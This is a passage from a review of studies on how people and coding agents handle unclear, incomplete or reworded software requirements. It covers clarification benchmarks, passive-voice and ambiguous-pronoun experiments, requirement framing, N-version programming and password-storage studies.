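(*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives 70.4 percent for the full issue. That figure seems to belong to another set-up, in which the agent had to ask before starting.)

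The separate watcher recovered about nine tenths of the loss, while the single agent recovered two fifths. The 8-point gap is larger than the range Bjarnason and colleagues found over ten identical runs of any of their agents, so it is probably not due to chance.

According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, the agent with a watcher asked on 68.8 percent of the tasks, about three questions each time. By the post's figures, it solved 66 percent of the tasks where it asked, while the agent that couldn't ask solved about 44 percent of those same tasks. Both solved about 77 percent of the remaining tasks. The agent with a watcher therefore asked where the answers were useful, though it may simply have asked when a task was hard. Every issue in this comparison had lost information, so the results don't show how often it would have asked about a complete one.

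More than half of the issues were solvable without any questions. The agent probably had no need to ask about some of the shortened issues that *Ambig-SWE* counts as missed.

### Gaps that nobody could guess

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made it hard for models to succeed by guessing. People inserted three to five gaps, ambiguities or contradictions into each of 300 tasks, half from SWE-Bench Pro and half about querying databases. The researchers kept a task only if models without help solved it at most 5 percent of the time. A language model held the missing details and revealed each one only when asked about that particular gap.

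On the software tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about only 24 to 36 percent of the gaps. With three attempts, they solved 1 to 9 percent of the tasks, compared with 67 to 85 percent when they had all the information. The share of tasks solved is lower than the share of gaps asked about because one missed gap is enough to fail a task. If a model had a 36 percent chance of finding each of four independent gaps, it would find all four in fewer than 2 percent of tasks.

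Many of these gaps did not show in the description. A request to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database sounds complete, but nothing defines "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had only the text. A person who read only the description would presumably miss many of them too, but Trinh and colleagues report no human results.

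The newest models still lose requirements after being told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on software jobs from the freelance website Upwork, where each job was worth at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client until the agent was satisfied, then had to build the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answered questions about what the client wanted.

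GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5 percent on those questions, and its software passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks, the best result of nine models. Since each task has about five questions, an average of 87.5 percent means that in many tasks the agent had not fully understood at least one requirement. The other failures must have come from errors in turning understood requirements into code.

### What engineers notice

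The evidence on professional engineers comes mainly from people who checked benchmark tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers screened 1,699 issues from the original SWE-bench, three to an issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that they flagged 38.3 percent as underspecified. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so one developer's doubts were enough to flag an issue.

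This is good evidence that experienced developers find many real issue descriptions unclear when asked to judge clarity. It doesn't show that they would have asked for clarification if their job had been to fix the bug. Each SWE-bench issue comes with the code change that resolved it, so some developer had fixed each of the flagged issues. Those developers knew the project and could discuss the issue with others, whereas the reviewers were judging the written description.

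*SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes a more thorough audit. Language models, with some human help, first flagged 200 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as possibly defective. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking each suspected defect against the tests and the reference solution. The team finally classed 141 tasks, or 19 percent of the benchmark, as having tests that required something the description never stated. In another 15, the description contradicted the tests.

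One description included an instruction to use the name of an application's folder if no other name was available. Two agents did so and reported `Sample.app`. The test required `Sample`, because the reference solution removed the `.app` ending, a step the description didn't mention. An engineer could easily understand the instruction perfectly and have no reason to ask about it, since the gap is visible only when the description is compared with the test.

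Gaps like this were easy to miss, even with the tests available. The team repaired 119 of the 141 tasks, and 94 of those repairs came from a final review of the whole collection, after two earlier rounds of auditing.

After each correction, the project also had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write code from the new description alone. The team kept the correction only if that code passed the hidden tests, so we know a person could succeed with the repaired text. The engineers didn't write code from the defective versions in this way, so we can't tell how many they would have got right or how often they would have asked for help.

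### Whether people cope because they ask

Asking questions can explain why people tolerate poor descriptions only if developers notice the defect, ask before they build the wrong thing, and get a useful answer. The screening of benchmark tasks provides evidence only about noticing, and only by people whose job was to look for defects. The experiments with simulated users show that answers can help a model a great deal. None of these studies counts how often developers ask before coding from an unclear requirement. Larbi and colleagues call a request for clarification the "typical response" of a human developer, and Edwards and Schuster say developers do it "naturally", but neither paper measures it.

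Asking clarifying questions is also a poor explanation for tolerance of rewording that keeps all the information. If "locate" replaces "find", there is nothing to ask about, and a person who handles the change well does so by understanding the sentence. Questions could give people an advantage when information is missing, but a model allowed to ask the same questions could share it.

Developers also fill many gaps that the issue leaves open. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) examined 163 real issues that developers had resolved and found an average of 4.5 implicit points per issue that mattered for the implementation. Some developers may have asked about these points, while others probably inferred the answer from their knowledge of the project or made the choice themselves, and so decided what counted as correct.

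The real conversations behind *SWE-Clar* are the closest thing to a record of people clarifying requirements. Li and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to find requirements missing from the client's first request, and noted when each one first came up between the client and the freelancer. In conversations with such requirements, an average of 69 percent appeared in the first quarter of the period between the first and last messages, so freelancers learned much of what was missing fairly early. Nearly a third came up later, when a change would probably have taken more work. The figures don't separate the requirements freelancers asked about from those the client volunteered, and the timestamps don't show whether coding had already begun.

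## People designing from reworded requirements

Researchers in requirements engineering have run controlled experiments in which people produced designs, rather than programs, from differently worded requirements. In one series, participants drew diagrams from sentences with active verbs, passive verbs or an unclear pronoun. In another, they sketched an app's screens from a list of either "requirements" or "ideas".

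### Active and passive sentences

Writing guidelines often advise against the passive voice in requirements because it can hide who does what. Femmer, Kučera and Vetrò (2014), in *On The Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modelling*, tested whether the passive voice causes problems for readers. They gave students at the Technical University of Munich seven one-sentence requirements. One group received the original passive sentences, and the other received active versions that the researchers wrote. The table shows parts of three pairs.

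| Passive | Active |
|---|---|
| "All transaction details shall be obtained" | "The system shall obtain all transaction details" |
| "whenever the instrument cluster is activated" | "whenever the system activates the instrument cluster" |
| "Dependent on which turn signal is set" | "dependent on which turn the driver set the turn signal" |

For each requirement, the students drew a domain model, which is a diagram of the actors, objects and relations that a requirement describes. The last requirement in the table says that an arrow should blink in the direction of the turn signal. Its model should look like this:

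```
Driver --sets--> Signal --lights up--> Arrow
```

The researchers compared each diagram with their own solution and counted the missing elements. They accepted synonyms and ignored the names and directions of the relations. Of the nineteen students who took part, they excluded four from the analysis: two who did badly on a short test of requirements engineering, one who misunderstood the task and one who didn't finish. That left seven students with active sentences and eight with passive ones. The table shows the average number of missing elements per student across all seven requirements.

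| Missing | Active | Passive | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Objects | 1.29 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| Relations | 4.14 | 7.88 | 0.02 |

Femmer and colleagues conclude that readers can usually work out the actors and objects from context, but that the passive voice makes it harder to see how they are connected. The turn signal requirement was an exception, because the passive group did much worse at identifying the driver. Only the active version mentions a driver, so the students in the passive group had less information as well as a different sentence form. In the transaction example, the active version adds only "the system", which most readers could infer.

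The result for relations may also depend on a few individuals. Three of the nine students who originally received passive sentences couldn't draw relations at all, even though they identified the actors and objects fairly well. Femmer and colleagues take this as further evidence that the passive voice obscures relations, but these students may not have understood how to draw them. If they were the only students with that difficulty, random assignment would still put all three in the passive group about 9 percent of the time.

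### A second analysis of the same diagrams

Ten years later, Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the data in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements*. They repeated the original tests and got p-values about twice as large, probably because the original researchers had tested only for harm from the passive voice, while they tested for a difference in either direction. The result for relations was still significant (p = 0.03).

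Their main objection was that the original analysis ignored other causes. Some students are better at drawing domain models, and some requirements are harder. A student who leaves out an object also can't draw a relation to it, so missing objects lead to missing relations. To take account of these causes, the researchers used a Bayesian analysis, which works roughly like this:

1. List the factors that could affect the result, such as voice, experience and the difficulty of the sentence.
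2. Give each factor a starting range of plausible effects, centered on no effect.
3. Use the data to shift each range toward the effects that best explain the diagrams.
4. Simulate many pairs of diagrams by a representative participant, one from a passive sentence and one from an active sentence, and compare them.

The result is a range of possible effects with a probability for each, rather than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues (2024) report in *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* that the diagram drawn from the passive wording had more missing relations in about 34 percent of cases, fewer in 17 percent and the same number in 48 percent.

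Even if voice made no difference, some pairs of diagrams would differ by chance, and the passive one would be worse about as often as it was better. Instead, it was worse in 34 percent of pairs and better in 17 percent. The model's best estimate is that the passive voice doubles the odds of missing a relation, but the interval runs from a reduction of about 40 percent to a nearly sevenfold increase. Such a wide range isn't surprising with 15 students.

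The team first presented the more cautious result largely as a benefit of Bayesian methods. *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses* corrects this by changing one part of the analysis at a time:

| Factors in the Bayesian analysis | More missing | Fewer missing | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 51% | 15% | 34% |
| The full set in the 2024 reanalysis | 34% | 17% | 48% |
| The set the team later preferred | 39% | 14% | 47% |

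Most of the change came from adding factors. The preferred set of factors, which keeps differences in skill and difficulty but drops two crude measures of experience, predicted the data better. A conventional analysis with this set gave an interval that just excluded zero. The team's own best estimate is therefore slightly less favorable to the passive voice than the often-repeated 34 percent.

Adjusting for missing objects may also hide some of the harm done by passive sentences. If a passive sentence causes a reader to overlook an object, and the reader therefore leaves out a relation as well, the passive voice caused both mistakes. An analysis that holds the number of missing objects constant excludes relations lost this way, so it doesn't measure the full effect of passive sentences on the diagrams.

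### Passive voice and unclear pronouns

The team also ran a new experiment with 25 participants, described in *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2024). Nineteen participants worked at six companies, and six were students at two universities. Ten were developers, six software architects and five requirements engineers. All spoke fluent English, but none were native speakers, so the results may not apply to people reading requirements in their first language.

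Each participant drew domain models for four sentences adapted from the specification of a system that processes data from a Mars mission. One sentence had no deliberate defect, one was in the passive voice, one contained an ambiguous pronoun and one had both defects. After a practice sentence, the participants saw the four sentences in different orders.

The sentence with both defects is about research objects. It says that each one is put into a data format called JSON-LD and "stored in a document database if it contains a CC license". (A CC, or Creative Commons, license lets other people reuse a work.) To draw the correct model, a reader has to work out two things:

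| Question | Intended answer | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| What stores the research object? | The data processing unit | The sentence doesn't mention it |
| What contains the license? | The research object | "It" could also refer to the format or the database |

The diagram should therefore include the data processing unit and connect the license to the research object. If a reader connects the license to the database instead, that relation is wrong, and software based on the diagram might check the wrong thing.

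The team again used a Bayesian model to simulate pairs of diagrams. The table shows how often the sentence with a defect led to more errors than the plain sentence, and then how often it led to fewer. "Entities" means actors and objects together.

| Error | Passive voice | Ambiguous pronoun | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entities | 32.5% / 29.6% | 40.1% / 24.7% | 35.6% / 27.4% |
| Superfluous entities | 22.5% / 26.6% | 33.3% / 22.5% | 24.6% / 26.4% |
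| Missing relations | 45.0% / 25.0% | 51.2% / 20.2% | 49.4% / 22.2% |
| Wrong relations | 11.5% / 10.5% | 44.6% / 5.2% | 31.5% / 6.9% |

The clearest effect was that of ambiguous pronouns on wrong relations. Passive voice had almost no effect on wrong relations. Frattini and colleagues conclude that ambiguous pronouns deserve dedicated attention from organizations but passive voice doesn't.

The difference is much smaller for missing relations, where the gap between "more" and "fewer" is 20 percentage points for the passive voice and 31 for the pronoun. When a passive diagram and a plain one differed, the passive one was worse 64 percent of the time, close to the 67 percent from the reanalysis of the 2014 data. By the model's estimate, the passive voice raises the odds of missing a relation by about 46 percent. The plausible range runs from odds about a quarter lower to odds nearly three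 times as high, so the effect is small only if the true value is toward the lower end.

### Different sentences, different problems

The most serious weakness of the 2024 experiment is that each defect was in a different sentence. The plain sentence was also a separate requirement, rather than a defective one with a clearer pronoun, so its subject or structure may have made it easier to draw. Every participant got all the sentences, whereas the 2014 experiment gave its two wordings to different people but kept the content mostly the same.

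A better design would use all four forms of each requirement and rotate them across participants, so that each participant saw every requirement once and every form once. Differences in participants' skill and in the requirements' content would then largely cancel out, without more participants.

The results suggest that the sentences' content mattered. The sentence with both defects led to fewer wrong relations than the one with only an ambiguous pronoun, which would be odd if the pronoun were equally confusing in both. It may be easier to guess that a license belongs to a research object than to resolve the pronoun in the other sentence, where a processing unit stores telemetric data and "therefore, it needs to comply with the FAIR principles of data storage" (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable). "It" could be the unit or the data. A developer might build the same software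 either way, so a wrong relation in a diagram doesn't always lead to a wrong program.

Conventional tests on the same diagrams found a significant increase in missing entities, from an average of 0.23 per diagram for the plain sentence to 0.81 for the passive one. The Bayesian comparison found almost no effect, but its predictions don't fit these averages well. In 29.6 percent of its simulated pairs, the passive diagram had fewer missing entities than the plain one. That can happen only when the plain diagram is missing at least one entity, and with an average of 0.23, at most 23 percent of plain diagrams are.

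This may be partly because the simulation describes a representative participant, not the whole sample. The starting assumptions may explain more of it, because they center on a 27 percent chance of missing any given entity, and with only 25 people such assumptions can noticeably affect the result.

(The printed averages have problems of their own. They fit 26 participants, not 25. They also give the passive sentence more wrong relations than the one with an ambiguous pronoun, which contradicts both analyses and is probably a mistake.)

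Earlier work gives the finding about pronouns some independent support. Frattini and colleagues cite an experiment by Kamsties and colleagues in which students misinterpreted between 20 and 37 percent of the ambiguous pronouns when converting requirements into a more formal notation. They also cite a study by Krisch and Houdek in which subject-matter experts rated most passive requirements as unproblematic because the surrounding text supplied what the sentence left out. Participants in both diagram experiments had little surrounding text, so the passive voice may cause less trouble in a full specification.

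Both defects change more than the wording. A passive sentence keeps all the information if it adds "by the data processing unit", but these sentences left that phrase out. An ambiguous pronoun allows a second meaning, and a reader can choose it without misreading the sentence. Domain knowledge helps in that case, and the pronoun did seem to do less harm among people who had more of it, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm this.

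### The same list as requirements or ideas

A label can also indicate how seriously to take a requirement. Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve (2014) gave 42 people the same 25 features for a health and fitness app and an hour to sketch a design on blank phone screens. One group received the features as "requirements", with sentences such as "The system shall measure calorie intake". The other received them as "ideas", with "might" in place of "shall". Judges rated the designs for originality.

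*Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2019) added practicality ratings for the same 42 designs and reports a new experiment with 34 students in Finland. The paper presents the older data as its first experiment, so people sometimes count the 42 participants twice. In the new experiment, the requirements list also had five priority levels, which seven of the researchers' colleagues helped set.

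In both experiments, two judges scored each anonymous design from 1 to 5, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the average scores, with the number of designs that scored 4 or 5 in brackets.

| Experiment and label | Originality | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| UK, ideas | 3.43 (12 of 21) | 2.52 (5 of 21) |
| UK, requirements | 2.67 (1 of 21) | 3.48 (11 of 21) |
| Finland, ideas | 3.06 (8 of 17) | 1.94 (1 of 17) |
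| Finland, prioritized requirements | 2.06 (2 of 17) | 3.12 (9 of 17) |

All four differences are statistically significant, and the pattern is the same in two countries with different judges, so this result is better supported than the passive-voice one. The size of the effect is less certain. In a random pair of UK designs, one from each group, the "ideas" design was 49 percentage points more likely to be the more original of the two than the less original, with an interval from 13 to 74. The other three differences are similar in size, and their intervals start at 5 to 7 points.

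The effects on originality and practicality may be a single effect. The judges defined originality as being absent from similar apps, and practicality as being straightforward and suitable for actual use, so a conventional design will tend to score low on originality and high on practicality. The "ideas" label didn't make designs better overall. In Finland, nearly half of the designs based on ideas received the lowest possible score for practicality.

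### Whether "might" and "shall" mean the same thing

Mohanani and colleagues treat their result as a framing effect, in which people respond differently to the same problem when it is worded differently. In the standard example, by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most participants preferred a treatment certain to save 200 people over a gamble with the same expected result. When the researchers described the same certain outcome as 400 people dying, most chose the gamble. This is strong evidence that rewording alone can change human decisions, but it isn't evidence about software.

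In a specification, "The system shall measure calorie intake" normally makes the feature mandatory, while "The system might measure calorie intake" leaves the designer free to drop it. A designer who drops a possible feature and invents something else has therefore followed the instructions. If someone wrote tests for all 25 features, designs based on "ideas" would probably fail more of them, but it would be unfair to blame their designers for misreading the list.

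The participants responded sensibly to the wording when they rated how important the list was for guiding their design. Those given requirements gave a median rating of 4 out of 5, while those given ideas gave a median of 3 in the UK and 2 in Finland.

We also can't tell from the experiments which part of the wording mattered. The heading and the verb changed together, and in Finland the requirements also came with priorities, which are extra information about what the client wants. No Finnish group received requirements without priorities, so the effect of the priorities is unknown.

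### Looking for the cause

Mohanani and colleagues suspected "requirements fixation", a tendency to rely too heavily on anything labeled a requirement. Their questionnaire gave limited support for this explanation. If designs were less original because participants saw the list as important, adjusting for the importance ratings should have greatly weakened the correlation between the label and originality. It barely changed, from −0.43 to −0.40. The correlation between the label and practicality fell more, from 0.34 to 0.20, which the researchers hadn't expected. A single question may be a poor measure of fixation, so these results don't rule the explanation out.

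Mohanani, Ralph and colleagues (2021) observed people's reasoning more directly in *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*. They recorded 21 pairs talking while they designed the same app. Nine pairs were professional developers from one company, and 12 were students. In transcripts of the conversations, the researchers counted 1,006 signs of fixation, such as accepting a requirement without discussion, and 298 signs of critical thinking, such as questioning a requirement.

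| Behavior | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Accepting an early design idea without discussion | 517 |
| Accepting a requirement without discussion | 178 |
| Accepting a priority level without discussion | 145 |
| Discussing a design decision critically | 199 |
| Questioning a priority level | 14 |
| Questioning a requirement | 4 |

The last number is striking because the researchers had deliberately included dubious and inconsistent items in the list. But every pair received prioritized requirements and none received ideas, so the study can't show that the label caused the lack of questioning. Also, more than half of the signs of fixation were cases of people accepting their own early ideas, which could easily happen with any kind of list.

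Counting also overstates fixation relative to critical discussion, because a pair can accept a requirement in two words, while a critical discussion may last several minutes and still count once. Pairs who accept a requirement without argument are often just doing what the client asked, especially when they have an hour to finish 25 features.

Experience didn't seem to reduce fixation. Professionals and students showed similar proportions of fixation and critical thinking, and pairs with more experience showed more signs of fixation (a correlation of 0.53). Mohanani and colleagues counted signs per session without adjusting for the length of the conversation, so the correlation may only mean that experienced pairs talked more.

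In the transcripts, only one of the 21 pairs mentioned needing to consult the client about ambiguous requirements. This gives some reason to doubt that developers always respond to poor requirements with questions, though the evidence is limited. No client was present, so the other pairs may have seen no point in raising it.

### Comparing people with models

None of these experiments gave the same requirements to a language model, and the people who checked edited prompts in the model experiments didn't write programs from them. The passive voice is one of the few changes researchers have tried on both people and models. Switching between active and passive lowered models' scores by less than 2 percentage points on average in *NLPerturbator* and had no significant effect on GitHub Copilot. The Munich students missed nearly twice as many relations with passive sentences as with active ones.

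This doesn't mean that models handle the passive voice better than people, because both the texts and the measures differ. In a docstring, the function performs the action, so a passive verb usually hides nothing, but in a requirement for a car or a data archive it can hide the actor, such as the driver or the processing unit. The students were measured by the relations missing from their diagrams, and the models by whether their code passed tests. Either might have done badly on one measure and well on the other.

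To compare people and models directly, researchers would give both the same reworded tasks and run the same tests on their programs. Frattini and colleagues suggest that studies like theirs could include language models, with model version and settings as factors, much as theirs included people's experience and domain knowledge.

Such a study would need many people to detect small differences. If about half of all attempts succeeded, detecting a 10-point difference between two wordings would take roughly 400 attempts per wording, or 80 people doing ten tasks each. Detecting a 2-point difference, about the size of the largest average loss from the passive voice in *NLPerturbator*, would take around 2,000 people.

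## Programmers writing code from the same or a slightly altered task

In a few other experiments, people wrote programs from a specification instead of drawing diagrams, and researchers tested the programs. In the best known of these, everyone worked from the same text, so it shows how much people's programs differ without any rewording, which is the baseline a study of rewording needs.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

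In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs the versions side by side and uses the majority's answer. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether this happens in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine.

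Each student wrote a Pascal program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The experiment had four steps:

1. All the students received the same specification and 15 worked examples, with instructions not to discuss the project with each other.
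2. They could send questions by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the researchers sent the answer to everyone.
3. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, different for each student.
4. The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 results for each input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

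The programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, but they usually behaved alike. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. All 27 were right on 98.4 percent of them. The table shows how many programs failed together on the rest. (The first row follows from the paper's other figures.)

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15,206 |
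| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 to 8 | 119 |

Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened only about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyzes the data. The students tended to make mistakes in the same places, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities.

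Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, blamed the result on a "casual programming process". Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led team had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs written by a method much closer to the one Avizienis recommended.

The average failure rate in a group like this depends heavily on individual students. One student's program accounted for 51 percent of all the failures, so leaving it out would have roughly halved the average. Counting flawless programs avoids that problem but isn't very precise either. About 22 percent of the programs here were flawless. If another 27 students had received a reworded specification, their percentage would have had to differ by about 22 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

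### Whether the students misread the specification

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, about half of which involved two or more programs. In their opinion, misreading explained none of the shared faults, because "none involve ambiguity, inconsistency, or deficiency in the specification". They describe two:

- Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs had to use a comparison function of limited precision, so the results differed in borderline cases.
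- More than one program tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is zero. The points are also in line when the angle is 180 degrees, which these students forgot.

The students seem to have understood the specification but made mistakes implementing it. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults more fully and found that some students had made equivalent mistakes, but in other cases apparently different mistakes caused programs to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly.

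This is good evidence that people can read the same clear text and still write different programs. It is weak evidence of how well they cope with unclear text, because the specification was unusually good. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to their students. They report that the students sent them few questions.

Ambiguity mattered more in some other projects. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* also describes 20 programs for one task, possibly the same ones as NASA's. Testing found 61 faults, seven of which were common to several programs. Most of the seven were trivial, but two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues (1984), in *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology*, report that two programs for shutting down the Halden nuclear reactor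 also exposed ambiguities and shared one error.

### The same specification given to coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification, word for word, to 23 models running in five agent programs (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Each model wrote one program in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

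| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

(Ron and colleagues say that 24 of the students' programs failed at least once, but the original table shows 21.)

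The agents did better, but the selection of programs favored them. The main test included all 27 students but left out the 21 agent attempts that had produced no program, crashed or given a wrong answer. The Shape of Code points out that the agents got no chance to fix these programs, so the weakest were left out of the results. The specification has also been public for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

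The students may not represent human programmers well either. The Shape of Code suggests that the 1986 error rate was higher than in later experiments with human programmers because the students were inexperienced. But the NASA programs failed on 0.6 percent of inputs on average, compared with 0.07 percent for the students' programs. The tasks differed, so neither comparison shows much about the programmers' skill.

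The agents' failures were even more concentrated than the students'. Ron and colleagues count 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs. Since only 21 programs failed, 16 of them must have had identical failures. The most common mistake was in the condition that checks whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one may contain them. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of about 5, but a circle with a radius of 1 is enough.

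The paper's introduction attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but its detailed analysis doesn't support this. The circle mistake is an error in geometry. The analysis identifies a real ambiguity in only two of the 15 conditions, where a program can compare either an angle or its complement with a threshold. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results with the limited-precision comparison function. Knight and Leveson blamed the very similar cosine fault on the students' understanding of numerical analysis, so whether a fault counts as a misreading depends partly on who classifies it.

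### Specifications in English and in formal notation

John Kelly and Avizienis varied the specification in an experiment published in 1983. Programmers wrote 18 programs for one problem from specifications in three notations: English, a semi-formal design language called PDL, and OBJ, a formal language based on algebra. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, explains that the three specifications were developed together. Knight and Leveson criticize the experiment because one person wrote all three, so that person's misunderstanding could have affected every version. Having a single author is an advantage for a study of wording, because one person can more easily keep the meaning the same.

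The results that Knight and Leveson later cited aren't broken down by notation, so they can't show whether people made more mistakes when working from English. Across all 18 programs, the average program failed on 27 percent of 100 test inputs, and Kelly and Avizienis found 21 related faults. The failure rate also comes from opponents of Avizienis in a heated dispute, though they concede that the test inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

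Even separate results for each notation would be hard to interpret. The eighteen programs average only six per notation, so one weak programmer could change a group's results. The notation also changes more than the wording. An author writing in a formal language may have to settle details that could stay vague in English, but a programmer who reads English easily may struggle with OBJ. A difference in failures could therefore come from the precision of the text or from the programmer's unfamiliarity with the notation.

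Kelly continued this work in McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992), *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, which examines nine programs for a communication protocol. It cites evidence that the choice of formal language can greatly affect the resulting program. That is plausible, but with only nine programs it is hard to separate the effect of the language from differences between programmers.

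### Passwords with and without a security instruction

The clearest experiment on an altered programming task added a requirement to store passwords securely. If a website stores passwords as plain text, anyone who steals the database can read them. Instead, the website should add a random value, called a salt, to each password and store a hash of the two. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.

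In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017) studied how 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn handled password storage when given eight hours to program user registration for a social network in Java. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) includes 18 of those students and 22 new ones, so the two papers cover 42 different people.

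Half of the 40 participants in the larger study heard that it was about password storage, and their task told them to store passwords securely. The other half heard that it was about the usability of programming interfaces, and their task didn't mention security. Within each half, ten students used Spring, a web framework with built-in functions for secure storage, and ten used JSF, where they had to write that part themselves.

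| | Told to store passwords securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a working registration page | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Tried to store passwords securely | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Stored passwords securely | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stored them securely using Spring | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Stored them securely using JSF | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Both groups produced the same number of working pages, so checking only whether a user could register would have shown no difference between them. The security standard was lenient. Any hash counted, salted or not, and a solution could count as secure even if the registration page didn't work.

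The difference in attempts is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001, corrected for multiple tests). The groups differed in experience: 15 of the students who received the instruction said they had stored passwords in a program before, compared with nine of the others. But none of those nine stored the passwords securely, so experience can't explain the gap. The size of the effect is less certain, because even if 14 percent of students would store passwords securely without being told to, a group of 20 would include none of them about 5 percent of the time.

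The students who weren't told gave different reasons:

- Eight didn't know that hashing and salting were important.
- Three cared more about making the page work.
- Three knew that security was necessary but didn't say why they had left it out.
- Two said it wasn't part of the task.
- Two wrongly believed their passwords were secure.
- Two had tried and failed.

The missing instruction revealed that the largest group lacked knowledge. The two who said security wasn't part of the task had read it correctly, because a program that stores passwords in plain text meets the description. Students were poor at predicting what they would have done without the instruction. Of the 14 who received it and believed they had followed it, nine said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway, but only two of the 20 students who didn't receive it tried to.

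These results show how much people can depend on an explicit instruction, but not how they respond to rewording, because the two groups had different requirements. The students who received the instruction also knew that the researchers would look at password storage, which may have increased the instruction's effect.

### Freelancers with a client

Students in a laboratory may not bother to protect passwords that no real user will enter. Some of the Bonn students said afterward that they would have added security if the researchers had asked. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, took the experiment out of the laboratory by hiring freelance developers.

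The magazine article *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* reports that many of the freelancers left out secure storage unless the client asked for it, and some did so even then. A sizable share of the methods the freelancers described as secure also fell well short of recommended practice. Inexperience and the laboratory setting therefore can't fully explain the students' results.

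The title of the freelancer study is presumably something a participant wrote to the client, which suggests that at least one freelancer noticed the requirement was incomplete and raised it. Taken literally, the offer to encrypt was still imperfect, because anyone who has the key can reverse encryption. The recommended practice is to hash passwords. *Don't Blame Developers!*, a thesis on the same series of studies, covers company developers as well as students and freelancers.

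### Differences between people and differences between runs

None of these experiments measured how much one person's program would change on a second attempt. If 20 people each write one program for a task and ten of the programs pass, the results can't show whether every person had an even chance of passing or whether ten of them would pass every time and the other ten never would.

| | Everyone passes half the time | Half always pass, half never do |
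|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that pass | 50% | 50% |
| Two people get different results | About 50% | About 50% |
| One person gets different results on two fresh attempts | 50% | 0% |

If a model passes ten of 20 runs with the same prompt, the model itself is inconsistent, but if ten of 20 people pass, their individual consistency could be anywhere between the two columns. Disagreement between people is therefore only an upper limit on how often the average person would get a different result on a fresh attempt, and it doesn't show how that person would respond to a reworded task.

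The 48 programs by coding agents match the 27 students' programs more closely than repeated runs of one model would, because each combination of agent program, model and language produced one program. But the 48 programs don't have 48 independent authors, because they come from at most 23 models, several of them from the same company, and some models contributed a program in each language. Ron and colleagues also point out that they didn't measure how much the programs would vary if the same configuration ran again.

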